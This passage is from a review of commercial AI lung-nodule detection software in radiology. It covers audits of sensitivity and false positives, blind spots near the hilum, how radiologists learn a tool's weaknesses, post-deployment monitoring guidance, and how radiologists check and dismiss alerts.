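| • its size | 70 | 10.8% |
| • its lobe | 50 | 7.7% |
| • its density | 40 | 6.2% |
| Discrepancy about other nodules only | 206 | 31.7% |

An actionable nodule is one that could change the patient's management, generally a solid or part-solid nodule of at least 6 mm. The reviewing radiologist agreed with the original report on all but two of the 546 scans with a discrepancy.

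The 84% figure counts scans with at least one discrepancy, and a single wrong detail was enough, so it isn't the share of scans with missed nodules. Of the 206 milder cases, 166 involved size. If a tool got each of ten details right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right on only 35% of scans. The audit doesn't separate missed nodules from false alerts in the 180 disagreements about whether a nodule was there, so it gives neither a sensitivity nor a false positive rate. It also gives no results for the hilum or any other region that might be a blind spot.

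The definition of "actionable" also seems to have been applied inconsistently. Two of the published examples of missed actionable nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm, well below the stated minimum size. If many of the 180 were this small, fewer of them would have mattered to patients.

The reviewer could see which findings came from the report and which from the tool, which may have biased the reviewer towards the report. But the radiologists could see the tool's output when they wrote their reports, which should have increased agreement between the two. Despite its loose definitions, the audit is good evidence that radiologists could not have copied this tool's output into their reports unchecked.

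A Dutch hospital got a much more favourable result with Aidence's Veye Chest, which it had been using for a year and a half. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team reports success with CAD software for lung nodules* describes how radiologists in Dordrecht tested the tool on 145 randomly chosen patients, 97 of whom had no nodules.

| | Manufacturer's specification | Dordrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 88% |
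| False positives per scan | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The test was too small to establish such a close match. The tool missed 11 nodules, which implies a total of about 92, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. The readers who set the reference standard also had access to the tool's marks, which may have biased their judgement in the tool's favour. Three of the 11 missed nodules were calcified and therefore very unlikely to be cancer.

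Some of the difference between the Boston and Dordrecht results comes from the scoring. The Dutch team based sensitivity on whether the tool found each nodule and recorded size errors separately. The tool mismeasured 23 nodules, and for 19 of these the radiologist's measurement was smaller. In Boston, each of the 23 errors would have counted as a discrepancy.

The Dordrecht result does not rule out the central blind spots that a British consultant noticed in Aidence's nodule software. If only a few of the 92 nodules were central, the software could have missed most of those few and still matched its specification.

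### Misses and false alarms in screening

Screening programmes usually count scans instead of nodules, because they have to decide whether to call a person back. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, a Siemens tool analysed the first scans of 990 Swedish women at high risk. It missed the relevant lesion on 23 scans and assigned too low a risk category on six more, so its sensitivity was 86%. None of these 29 scans showed a cancer that was treated before the study's cut-off date, and all 29 would have counted as negative under European criteria from 2025. This is reassuring about the kind of nodule the tool missed, although the study would not have counted a cancer diagnosed after the cut-off.

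In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed scans. Experts classified 147 of 779 scans as positive, while the AI classified 272 as positive. They agreed on 136 positive scans, so the experts considered half of the AI's positives negative. The AI called only 11 of the experts' positive scans negative. Nine people in the programme had lung cancer, so most of the experts' positives were not cancer either.

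### Chest X-rays, region by region

You, Park and colleagues (2023) measured regional differences more directly on chest X-rays in *The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system*. They tested a tool from the South Korean company VUNO, on sale since 2019, and divided the X-ray into the outer lung and a "danger zone" where people are known to miss nodules. The danger zone consisted of the apices (the tops of the lungs, partly covered by the collarbones), a central strip beside the mediastinum that includes the hila and the heart's shadow, and the lung behind the diaphragm.

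The test set had 300 X-rays. One hundred were normal, and the other 200 contained 216 nodules, split almost equally between the outer lung and the danger zone. Eight readers marked the nodules, first without the tool and four weeks later with it. The table shows the share of nodules that each group found without the tool.

| Region | Nodules | Tool | Chest radiologists | Other radiologists | Trainees |
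|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer lung | 107 | 83% | 85% | 77% | 75% |
| Apices | 33 | 88% | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| Beside the mediastinum | 59 | 53% | 79% | 53% | 58% |
| Behind the diaphragm | 17 | 59% | 85% | 41% | 35% |

The apices were a danger zone for less specialised readers but not for the tool. But the tool missed 28 of 59 nodules beside the mediastinum, where it did no better than the general radiologists and much worse than the chest radiologists. Nodules in the danger zone were larger on average than those in the outer lung (18 mm compared with 16 mm), so small size does not explain the misses. All four of the danger-zone nodules over 2 cm that the tool missed were beside the mediastinum.

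With the tool's help, trainees found 66% of the danger-zone nodules instead of 57%, while the chest radiologists stayed at 82%. Some of the trainees' gain could come from practice, because everyone read the X-rays without the tool first. The conditions were also favourable, because the study by You and colleagues included only nodules that could be identified on the X-ray once the CT findings were known, and excluded patients whose other lung disease might have hidden them.

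Other X-ray software has a similar weakness in the central chest. *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Shimazaki, Ueda and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that found 73% of the lesions in its test set. Its sensitivity was 87% for cancers in the open lung but only 50 to 64% for those that overlapped the apices, hila, chest wall, heart or diaphragm.

Hamanaka and Oda (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?*, examined EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, a commercial tool from LPIXEL in routine use at a Japanese hospital. They looked back at 174 patients who had surgery for malignant lung tumours and found that the tool had marked the tumour beforehand in 90 of them (52%). Excluding very early, non-invasive cancers left 156 patients, among whom the tool detected 79% of tumours in the middle of the lung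 field, 44% in the lower field and 30% at the hilum.

The hilar figure is based on about ten patients, so the true rate could be from roughly 11% to 60%. Hamanaka and Oda also counted a tumour as detected if the tool marked it on at least one of the patient's X-rays, and 104 patients had more than three X-rays, so their figures are probably higher than the detection rate on a single X-ray. In ten patients, the tool marked the tumour on some X-rays and not on others.

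Some of these misses were by design, because the tool is meant to find solid, roughly circular nodules of 0.5 to 3 cm that do not overlap other organs. A tumour at the hilum almost always overlaps another structure. Among the tumours the tool missed, 35 overlapped normal structures or lay below the diaphragm, and physicians could see eight of those 35.

In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025) ran a commercial tool on old X-rays of Welsh patients who later turned out to have lung cancer. The tool marked several cancers at the hilum and beside the mediastinum that the original reports had missed. For example, a radiologist had reported an 87-year-old man's X-ray as normal, including the hila. The tool marked the right hilum, where a CT sixteen months later showed a stage IV cancer.

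These cases show that a hilar alert can be right when a radiologist has called the hilum normal, so a radiologist who dismissed every hilar alert because of the region's reputation would miss some cancers. They do not show that the tool is reliable in the region, because Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues chose them for teaching and do not say how many hilar cancers the tool missed.

The largest recent X-ray comparison gives no results by region. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three LPIXEL models on 1,847 Japanese screening X-rays with suspected cancer. The models detected 63 to 77% of the abnormalities, while the doctors who first read the images detected 59%. All three models did much worse on very subtle lesions. The test somewhat favoured the software because the expert second reader's judgement was the reference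 standard, so lesions that reader missed could not count against the models.

Some other published figures are almost useless because they come from so few cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, from an emergency department, reports a sensitivity for nodules of 33.3%, with a confidence interval from 9.9% to 65.1%. Those figures correspond to about four nodules found out of twelve.

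### Cancers at the hilum and inside the airways

Very little direct evidence exists on how commercial CT tools perform on hilar and endobronchial cancers. Watanabe and colleagues counted central lesions as one group, without separating nodules near the hilum from tumours inside a bronchus. No published sensitivity of a commercial CT tool for endobronchial cancer could be found as of October 2026. The direct evidence is limited to individual cases, such as the nodule inside a bronchus that one of the tools in Liang and colleagues' study missed.

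Hamanaka and Oda describe a similar failure on X-rays. LPIXEL's tool missed a 4 cm tumour inside a bronchus of the left lower lung. The tumour ran parallel to a vessel, partly overlapped the heart, had a non-circular outline and exceeded the tool's 3 cm limit. Any one of these features could have been enough to make the tool miss it.

The only substantial measurement comes from a research detector that Hendrix and colleagues built for the airways, which found 79% of airway tumours. A company might hesitate to add this function because of the false positives. Two screening studies that they cite found airway nodules in 0.6% and 2% of people. If 1% of patients had one, 1,000 scans would contain about ten airway nodules. At its chosen threshold, the detector would find seven or eight of them and produce about 250 false positives, so only around 3% of its alerts would be correct. Many of the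 correct alerts would be on mucus, because half of the airway nodules in the study were not tumours.

Announcements of newer products do not show how well the software finds tumours inside the bronchi. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues 510(k) Clearance for AI-Powered Lung Cancer Detection*, describes Median's eyonis LCS, which received clearance in February, as software for nodules in the lung tissue itself. AuntMinnie's *AZmed granted CE mark for CT lung screening tool* gives a range of 3 to 30 mm for the French company AZmed's product, which excludes larger masses. Harrison.ai promotes its CT Chest software as "comprehensive", according to the trade outlet DAIC (2025), but a radiologist cannot tell from that word alone whether the software searches inside the bronchi or how many tumours it finds there. Until a company publishes such results, a scan without alerts gives little reason to think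 that the central airways are clear.

### What the false positives turn out to be

False positives tend to come from ordinary structures that look round from at least one direction, or from harmless changes that are as dense as a nodule. On an X-ray, they can also come from objects on the skin or outside the body that overlap the lung in the image.

| What is under the alert | Type of scan | Reported by |
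|---|---|---|
| Branching vessel | CT | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Joint between a rib and the breastbone | CT | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Fluid in the fissure between two lobes | CT | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Collapsed or scarred lung | CT | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Mucus, a breathing tube or the bulging back wall of the windpipe | CT, airway detector | Hendrix and colleagues |
| Vessel seen end-on | X-ray | Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues |
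| Nipple, breast or shoulder blade | X-ray | Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues |
| Rib, collarbone or hilar vessels overlapping the lung | X-ray | Yoshida and colleagues |

*Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) adds catheters, pleural plaques (patches of thickened pleura) and the needles of implanted ports to the list of false positives. Plaques are harder to dismiss than the others, because even a radiologist can't always tell one from a nodule at the edge of the lung.

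Kromrey and colleagues ran a tool from the Chinese company Infervision on the X-rays of 1,506 patients at a German hospital. The tool reported nodules in 16.5% of the patients, while radiologists who had seen its output reported them in 5.6%. The radiologists rejected the tool's finding in 173 patients and accepted it in about 75, which gives a positive predictive value of around 30%. They found nodules in only eight patients for whom the tool had reported none.

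The number of false positives depends partly on what the developer wanted the software to do. Yoshida and colleagues ran LPIXEL's three models on 5,784 normal X-rays.

| Model | Purpose | Abnormalities detected | False positives per 1,000 normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find nodules, with an emphasis on sensitivity | 65.8% | 81 |
| B | Model A, retrained to reduce false positives | 62.5% | 65 |
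| C | Find many kinds of lung opacity | 77.3% | 147 |
| First readers | | 59.3% | 2 |

Retraining model A removed a fifth of its false positives but lowered its detection rate by about three percentage points. Even the model with the fewest false positives produced more than thirty times as many as the doctors. Unlike the software, the doctors could compare most X-rays with earlier ones, which makes it much easier to dismiss a scar that has looked the same for years.

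Most disagreements between a tool and a report turn out to be unimportant. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) used software to compare 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the finished reports. The software flagged 5,289 for a possible missed finding, most often a nodule or mass. An outside radiologist employed by the software's manufacturer dismissed 99.1% of these, taking about three seconds each. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the remaining 47, including 25 missed nodules.

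The dismissed cases included findings that the report mentioned only vaguely, for instance as "known extensive disease", and real findings that were clinically unimportant, so not all of them were strictly false positives. Some real nodules may also have been wrongly dismissed, because the reviewer worked very quickly and without earlier images, and nobody checked the dismissed cases against CT.

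## How radiologists find out where their tool fails

Published tests seldom report a tool's errors by region, and a hospital's patients, scanners and settings may differ from those in the tests. Radiologists therefore learn much of what they know about a tool's weak spots by using it. Three research teams have interviewed hospital staff about working with such tools, but none measured whether the staff's beliefs were right.

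### What users of Veye told their interviewers

Farič and colleagues interviewed 39 people about Veye Lung Nodules between February and December 2022. Twenty-two were on the clinical side: 11 consultant radiologists, three trainees, two radiographers (the staff who take the images) and six people who managed projects, imaging systems or clinical information. Five others were outside experts, and the remaining 12 were patients with no experience of the tool. The study's evidence on learning the tool therefore comes from about 16 people. Their hospitals had used Veye for between six months and more than five years, and in some clinics the interviewee was the only user.

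Radiologists learned where the tool failed partly by comparing its marks with their own reading. One consultant, who used Veye as a second reader, reviewed the lungs in the usual way before checking the tool's results, then returned to the images if it had marked something new.

The radiologists periodically assessed themselves on standard sets of scans as part of their hospitals' quality audits, and they could also test Veye this way. If experts have already established which nodules a test set contains, radiologists can find even those that both they and the tool miss. But they learn little about the tool's performance at the hilum unless the set includes enough hilar lesions. Farič and colleagues do not describe the contents of the sets or report any scores.

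Users grew more confident the longer they worked with Veye, although the initial familiarisation took no more than three months. Aidence, the developer, trained the staff and gave the hospitals a dedicated project manager, who recorded their concerns and passed them on. Farič and colleagues doubt that the company could support later customers as closely.

Users were familiar with the tool's false positives. A radiologist in Belgium said that Veye sometimes outlined a vessel or a benign pleural plaque, and that users ignored these marks without losing much time.

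The account of Veye's blind spots near the mediastinum and in the central airways comes from one consultant at one hospital. In the printed quotation, the consultant places the first blind spot where the blood vessels meet "the head and the mediastinum". The lung's vessels do not meet the head, so the consultant probably said "hila" or "hilum" and the transcriber misheard. Farič and colleagues write that "some radiologists" had recognised such areas, but this is the only account they print. They don't say whether the consultant came across missed lesions, heard about them from a colleague, or learned of the weakness during Aidence's training.

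The consultant's claim about Veye is plausible, since Fujifilm's CT tool was also weaker in the central lung at Yamanashi, and there are good anatomical reasons for software to perform worse there. But nobody in the study tested it. Another interviewee, an interventional radiologist who used Veye at a different hospital, was confident that it would pick up basically everything that looked like a nodule, and had stopped making the in-depth checks that used to be routine. If the consultant was right about the hilum, this confidence was misplaced in that region.

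Farič and colleagues conclude that detailed knowledge of the tool let users rely "selectively and appropriately" on its alerts. In the interviews, users said they relied on the alerts selectively. But the researchers collected no performance data, so they could not establish how often users were right to accept or dismiss an alert, which they needed to know to call that reliance appropriate.

The interviewees may also have known the tool better, or liked it more, than the clinicians who did not take part. Aidence held the NHS grant for the wider evaluation that included the study, and its project manager supplied the first contacts at each hospital. Farič and colleagues state that the company did not influence their findings. Another 27 clinicians were invited but did not reply.

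### A hospital where some users stopped looking

Experience with a tool in Brisbane was much less positive. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of a commercial CT tool at a large public hospital. They conducted 43 interviews: 16 before the eight-week rollout, nine during it and 18 afterwards. The tool marks findings in several organs, so not every complaint concerned the lungs. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and reported good experiences.

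False positives shaped many people's first impressions. One registrar (a trainee radiologist) said the tool marked things that were not nodules, which meant going back to the images anyway. A consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the colon. The tool also produced many extra images and tables, and some users did not know what to do with them.

Staff received little help making sense of this. One registrar remembered a single meeting where someone announced the tool, and another had "just figured it out". The vendor gave a demonstration partway through the rollout, but not everyone attended. Staff also rotated through the department and often left, so many used the tool only intermittently. Only nine people took part in more than one round of interviews. In a department with this much turnover, a radiologist who has learned how a tool tends to behave may leave before telling colleagues.

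Users eventually settled into different routines. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared their own findings with the tool's, much as the Veye users did. Another usually wrote the report before opening the tool's output and seldom changed the report afterwards. A third called the output clutter and usually ignored it because checking every little dot slowed the work down.

Ignoring the tool may have been reasonable if very few of its alerts were useful. Naicker and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, so their study leaves this unclear. But users who never open the output also stop learning how the tool performs. Naicker and colleagues report that mistrust from the first weeks persisted even after the tool's performance improved. Users who had given up on it could not notice the improvement.

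The difference between Brisbane and the Veye hospitals may not be due to training alone, because the products and the choice of interviewees also differed. Naicker and colleagues deliberately sampled people of different professions and seniority within one department, which made them more likely to hear from reluctant users.

### Alerts that radiographers suspect are false

Learning from a false positive can be harder on chest X-rays. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, studied a tool that marks possible signs of lung cancer on X-rays. They held 34 interviews with staff from five hospital departments, 11 before the tool arrived and 23 afterwards. None of these departments had used an AI tool before. Some radiographers in England report X-rays themselves, including several of those interviewed.

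Staff worried that the tool marked too many abnormalities and would send more patients for CT. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to go along with an alert even when they suspected it was false. The researchers attribute this caution to the radiographers' continued responsibility for their reports, which the training before the rollout had stressed. They don't say how many radiographers behaved this way or how often.

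This caution affects what radiographers can learn. If they accept a doubtful alert and the patient has a CT, the scan may show whether the alert was right. Some patients in the trial could have a CT on the same day. But radiographers learn from the CT only if they see the result, and the interviews don't establish whether they did. If they dismiss the alert, there may be no CT, so a wrong dismissal goes uncorrected. Radiographers may therefore learn the outcome of many alerts they accepted but of hardly any they dismissed.

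One consultant had a related worry, that trainees who had always worked with AI in the background might not be comfortable overriding it. They would also have less experience of reading scans alone, and so less judgement of their own to compare with the tool's.

### Why radiologists learn about false alarms first

An alert on a CT scan shows the radiologist where the possible error is. Radiologists can recognise a vessel in a few seconds by scrolling, and they soon see the same kinds of mistake again. In the test at Dordrecht, Veye produced about one false positive per scan. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 1,000 chest CTs a year would see about 250 false positives in the first three months, enough to learn the common types.

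Some of these judgements are wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a real nodule as a vessel will remember the alert as a false positive unless a later scan reveals the mistake.

When the tool misses a lesion, there is no mark to investigate. Radiologists learn of the miss immediately only if they find the lesion themselves and notice that the tool has not marked it. This is less likely in concurrent reading, where they may concentrate on the marked places and search the rest of the lung less carefully.

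If the radiologist misses the lesion too, no one notices either error that day. The lesion may show up on the next scan or when the patient develops symptoms. The Welsh man whose hilar cancer a radiologist had overlooked on an X-ray did not have the CT that showed it until sixteen months later. A harmless nodule may never be found. Even when a missed cancer is found, a different radiologist may be reading the new scan, and the first one learns of the mistake only if someone sends the case back. That person would also have to look up what the tool marked at the time, because the current version might mark the old scan differently.

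Radiologists' existing beliefs about a tool also affect the evidence they collect. The interventional radiologist who gave up in-depth checks will find fewer of the nodules that Veye leaves unmarked, so Veye will seem even more reliable. A radiologist who has heard that a tool is weak near the hilum will search there more carefully and find more of its misses, which strengthens the tool's bad reputation. That could happen even if the tool were no worse there than elsewhere.

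### How much one radiologist can learn in a year

One radiologist collects little evidence about central lesions. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest CTs a year, and 20 of them contain one central lesion each. The tool marks 12 of the 20 lesions, so its true sensitivity in this region is 60%. The radiologist, reading first without the tool, finds 15.

How much the radiologist can learn depends on whether the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same lesions. Their misses are unrelated in the middle column of the table and overlap in the right-hand column, as they might if some lesions are hard for both to detect because they are faint or lie against a vessel.

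| Central lesions in one year | Unrelated misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 9 | 11 |
| Found by the radiologist only | 6 | 4 |
| Marked by the tool only | 3 | 1 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 4 |
| **True sensitivity of the tool** | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| **Sensitivity as the radiologist sees it** | 9/15 = 60% | 11/15 = 73% |

The radiologist cannot calculate the true sensitivity, because he or she doesn't know about the lesions that both missed. The best available estimate is the share of the radiologist's own 15 finds that the tool also marked. If the misses are unrelated, this comes out right on average, but a single year's estimate is very imprecise. The approximate 95% margin of error for a sensitivity S estimated from n lesions is

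1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / n).

With S = 0.6 and n = 15, the margin is 25 percentage points, so the tool could be finding anywhere from 35% to 85% of central lesions. After five years and 75 lesions, the range is still 49% to 71%, assuming nobody has updated the tool.

If the misses overlap, the tool looks better than it is, and more experience does not correct this. The estimate becomes more precise but settles around 73% instead of 60%.

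A severe blind spot can still become obvious within a year. Suppose the tool finds 90% of nodules in the outer lung. If it were just as good in the centre, it would miss six or more of the radiologist's 15 central lesions in only about 0.2% of years, so a radiologist who counted that many misses would be right to suspect a problem. The British consultant described a weakness that affected even big lesions, which one person could plausibly notice.

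A milder weakness is much harder to notice. Fujifilm's tool found 82% of central lesions and 92% of peripheral ones at Yamanashi. A radiologist who reads 15 central lesions a year with a tool that finds 82% of them will see one miss or none in about 22% of years, and may conclude that the tool is reliable there. If the tool instead finds 92% of central lesions, the radiologist will still see three or more misses in about 11% of years, and may suspect a blind spot that does not exist.

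At these rates, the radiologist in the example would find about four central lesions during the three months of familiarisation, and the tool would have missed one or two of them. Three months is long enough to learn what a tool's false positives look like, but far too short to learn how well it works near the hilum. Few radiologists keep count anyway, and one large missed mass is probably easier to remember than several small nodules that the tool marked correctly.

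### When the tool changes

A radiologist's knowledge of a tool can also go out of date. At one of the hospitals that used Veye, a system upgrade led to a configuration problem that impaired the tool's performance. Until someone noticed, radiologists there had reason to trust the tool as much as before. Farič and colleagues do not report how long the problem lasted, how staff noticed it or which nodules it affected.

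Hospitals also change the settings on purpose. Clinicians who used Veye valued Aidence's local adjustments because these adapted the tool to their patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals test a tool on their own data first and adjust the threshold if needed.

Radiologists notice false positives more readily than missed nodules, so a hospital that relies on their impressions may set the tool's alert threshold too high. If radiologists complain about false positives and the hospital raises the threshold, they will see fewer wrong alerts and probably conclude that the tool has improved. The tool will also miss more nodules, but radiologists will hardly notice the additional misses.

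A new version of the tool can change its blind spots. If the developer has trained the new version on more central lesions, radiologists who still search the hilum with extra care lose only some time. An update that creates a new blind spot is more dangerous, because radiologists will keep trusting the tool in a region where it used to be reliable.

A tool's performance can change even when its software stays the same. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists changes in patients, scanners, scanning protocols and image reconstruction methods among the causes. If a hospital switches to thicker slices, for example, its tool may start to miss small nodules that it used to find. If the hospital starts using a screening tool on emergency patients, the share of alerts that are right (the PPV) will change, and radiologists' earlier sense of it will no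 longer apply.

Moving to another hospital has a similar effect, because the radiologist may find a different product there or the same product set to a different threshold. At the time of the Veye interviews, hospitals did not share figures on false positives and false negatives, partly because of rules on handling information. A hospital with a faulty configuration therefore couldn't see that its results differed from those of other hospitals. There was also no routine way for the consultant's warning about the hilum to reach radiologists at other hospitals that used Veye.

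### Local audits and shared results

Professional bodies now ask hospitals to monitor their tools systematically. In Britain, the main guidance is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which starts with an inventory. Since October 2024, regulations have required British providers to record the software that helps them interpret X-rays, CTs and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and year of installation. Radiologists can use this record to check whether the tool has changed since they last formed an opinion of it.

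The College also tells departments to put someone in charge of monitoring and to compare the tool's output regularly with a reference standard. Ideally, the standard is the pathology result or the patient's final outcome, but it may also be follow-up imaging or the radiologist's report. If the department uses the report, a lesion that both the tool and the radiologist missed counts as a correct result. Pathology or a later scan can reveal the missed lesion.

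Departments should also track how often radiologists and the tool disagree. The disagreement rate is easier to measure but, as the audit at Mass General Brigham showed, hard to interpret. Looking for patterns in the errors is more useful. The College asks departments to check whether a tool consistently misses a certain type of abnormality, and to include such patterns in staff training. It also wants vendors to explain where their tools are prone to error, and gives nodules next to the mediastinum as its example, without naming a product.

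A random audit is an inefficient way to find a central blind spot. To estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about

0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.10)² = 92 central lesions.

If 2% of scans contain a central lesion, someone would have to re-read about 4,600 scans. For tools that report X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the tool called normal. Such checks can reveal common kinds of error, but a few hundred scans would contain only a handful of central lesions.

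A hospital could instead start with patients later diagnosed with a central cancer and check what the tool had marked on their earlier scans. This would find many more relevant cases for the same effort, including some that both the radiologist and the tool had missed. It would not measure false positives or include lesions that nobody ever diagnosed.

Sharing results would help even more. Ten radiologists like the one in the example would together find 150 central lesions in a year, which would reduce the margin of error from 25 percentage points to about eight. Pooling works only if they use the same version of the tool with similar settings, and it does not remove the bias from lesions that both the radiologist and the tool miss. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages hospitals to share audit findings across NHS networks, and its registry of AI tools can help them find others using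 the same product. The College also tells hospitals to discuss AI errors at their learning meetings, to report adverse incidents to the national regulator, and to be especially watchful after a change to the software or the scanners.

The American College of Radiology has issued similar guidance for the United States. It advises practices to keep an inventory of their tools with the version and intended use of each, test new tools locally before deployment, and then watch for declining performance. The College also runs a registry called Assess-AI. Fornell reports in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the registry collects the tools' results, image data and radiologists' reports, with patients' identities removed, and shows each practice how well its tools are performing over time. A registry that uses reports as its standard can reveal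 a sudden change in a tool, such as the one after the upgrade at the Veye hospital, but it can't reveal lesions that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

Few hospitals seem to monitor their tools this thoroughly. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often depends on informal comments from users, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. Incident reports are a particularly poor source for missed nodules, because someone has to discover the miss before reporting it and staff rarely report problems with medical devices. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019. Even there, closer monitoring is a recent priority, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *State of the AI*, who also note that few accounts of how to do it have been published.

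Better public information could leave each hospital with fewer of a tool's failures to discover for itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. commission publishes blueprint for regulating AI in healthcare* reports that an independent commission has recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices and public access to safety information, but the government and the regulator still have to decide what to adopt. To show a radiologist how often a tool errs near the hilum, the published figures would need to give errors by region and by software version.

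## How a radiologist checks an alert and decides to dismiss it

Radiologists still have to judge each alert from the images, however well they know their tool. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is the fullest account of how they do this. It is an ethnographic study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours there, watched over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The chest department used a commercial tool that circles possible nodules on CT.

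### The steps of the check

The chest radiologists first read each scan without the tool. They scrolled quickly through the 5 mm slices for an overview, then more slowly through the 1 mm slices. Then they clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the tool's first circle. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool's marks differed from the radiologist's reading. Sometimes the tool had left out a nodule the radiologist had identified, but more often it had circled a spot the radiologist had not.

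The radiologist then zoomed in on the circle and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. On 1 mm slices, a 6 mm nodule appears in about six images and then disappears, whereas a vessel shifts a little from one slice to the next until it joins a larger branch. On 5 mm slices, the same nodule appears in only one or two images, and a vessel that bends sharply may too, so the two are harder to tell apart.

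Changing the contrast window can also help. A CT scan records more levels of density than a screen can clearly show at once, so the radiologist chooses a range, or window, to display in shades of grey. A lung window typically runs from about −1,350 to 150 HU, and a soft-tissue window from about −160 to 240 HU. In the soft-tissue window, healthy lung turns black and a faint ground-glass nodule disappears, but fat, soft tissue and calcium become easy to tell apart. One Urbanside radiologist decided a doubtful spot was a vessel after adjusting the window.

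Radiologists can also have the computer recut the stack of slices to show the scan from the front or the side. A flat scar may look round in one slice but like a line from the side. A bony spur near a rib joint may look like a separate dot until another view shows it joining the rib. These views are much coarser on a scan with 5 mm slices, so they help less there, and scrolling is also less reliable on those scans.

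Next, the radiologist looks for the same spot on earlier scans. An Urbanside radiologist who found a 3 mm nodule saw that it had also measured 3 mm five years before, and was then confident that it was benign. Small changes are harder to judge. A round nodule that grows from 5 to 6 mm in diameter gains 73% in volume, since (6/5)³ ≈ 1.73, but a slight measurement error on either scan could hide the 1 mm change or make a stable nodule seem to have grown.

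The radiologist also considers whether the nodule is large enough to need follow-up. Tools usually supply a diameter, but the radiologist has to check it. In one example from *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an audit at Mass General Brigham, the tool measured a ground-glass nodule at 8 mm, while the radiologist reported 5 mm.

Some spots remain doubtful after all these steps. A senior radiologist at Urbanside told students that they try to make a firm guess but sometimes ask for another scan because they cannot decide.

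Radiologists sometimes accept an alert on a vessel even after checking it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a test of an older program, Syngo Lung CAD Manager, in which most of the false positives that radiologists accepted were vessels and findings beside the bronchi. Vessels are among the most common false positives, so they could make up most of the accepted ones even if the check worked well and radiologists correctly dismissed nearly all the alerts on vessels.

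### No nodule, or no need for follow-up

A radiologist can dismiss an alert because there is no nodule at the marked spot, or because the nodule is real but too small or too stable to need follow-up. Only the first is an error by the tool. Radiologists who remember both as false alarms will think the tool is less accurate than it is.

The two judgements also depend on different evidence. The radiologist needs only the current scan to decide that a mark is a vessel, but deciding that a nodule can be left alone requires its size and density, any earlier scans, the patient's risk of cancer and a guideline that sets the limits.

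Those limits vary. The Urbanside radiologists associated malignancy with nodules above 5 mm. The Boston audit counted solid nodules of 6 mm or more as actionable, based on Lung-RADS, an American scale that sorts screening scans by how suspicious their findings are, with categories 3 and 4 counted as positive. Other guidelines apply to nodules found by accident, so a radiologist who uses a screening guideline for an emergency patient may dismiss a nodule that needs follow-up under the correct one.

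Stability is also less reassuring for subsolid nodules, meaning ground-glass and part-solid ones. *Pulmonary nodules* recommends monitoring them for longer than the two years used for solid nodules, because subsolid nodules are more likely to be cancer. A solid nodule of 8 mm or more in a high-risk patient may need a PET scan, a biopsy or surgery.

*Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, acknowledges that it is hard to identify the nodules that need surveillance. Part of the difficulty lies in the guidelines. Farhood Farjah of the University of Washington and colleagues examined whether the Fleischner Society's advice suits nodules found by accident. According to AuntMinnie's *How good is Fleischner criteria for incidental lung nodules*, the answer was not completely clear, partly because there is little data on how often such nodules are cancer. A radiologist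 can therefore follow a guideline correctly and still not know how much risk the patient faces.

When a radiologist dismisses an alert for a vessel or a 3 mm nodule, the report often doesn't mention the finding. A later reader then cannot tell whether the radiologist examined the alert and rejected it or never looked at it.

### Chest, breast and bone-age radiologists at Urbanside

The chest radiologists examined the marks that surprised them and often changed their reading. One had finished his own analysis when the tool showed three nodules he had not flagged. He investigated each one, added two to his findings and dismissed the third. Another quickly recognised two unexpected marks as parts of bones that protrude into the chest.

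These radiologists thought the extra work was worthwhile. When the tool failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. She was reluctant to write the report without the tool but eventually did. She explained that the tool occasionally found something real that she had overlooked, so she wanted to check it every time.

Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The radiologist works out what the tool may have marked, compares it with their own view and resolves any difference. The tool's marks come without explanations, so the radiologist has to find the reasons for them in the images.

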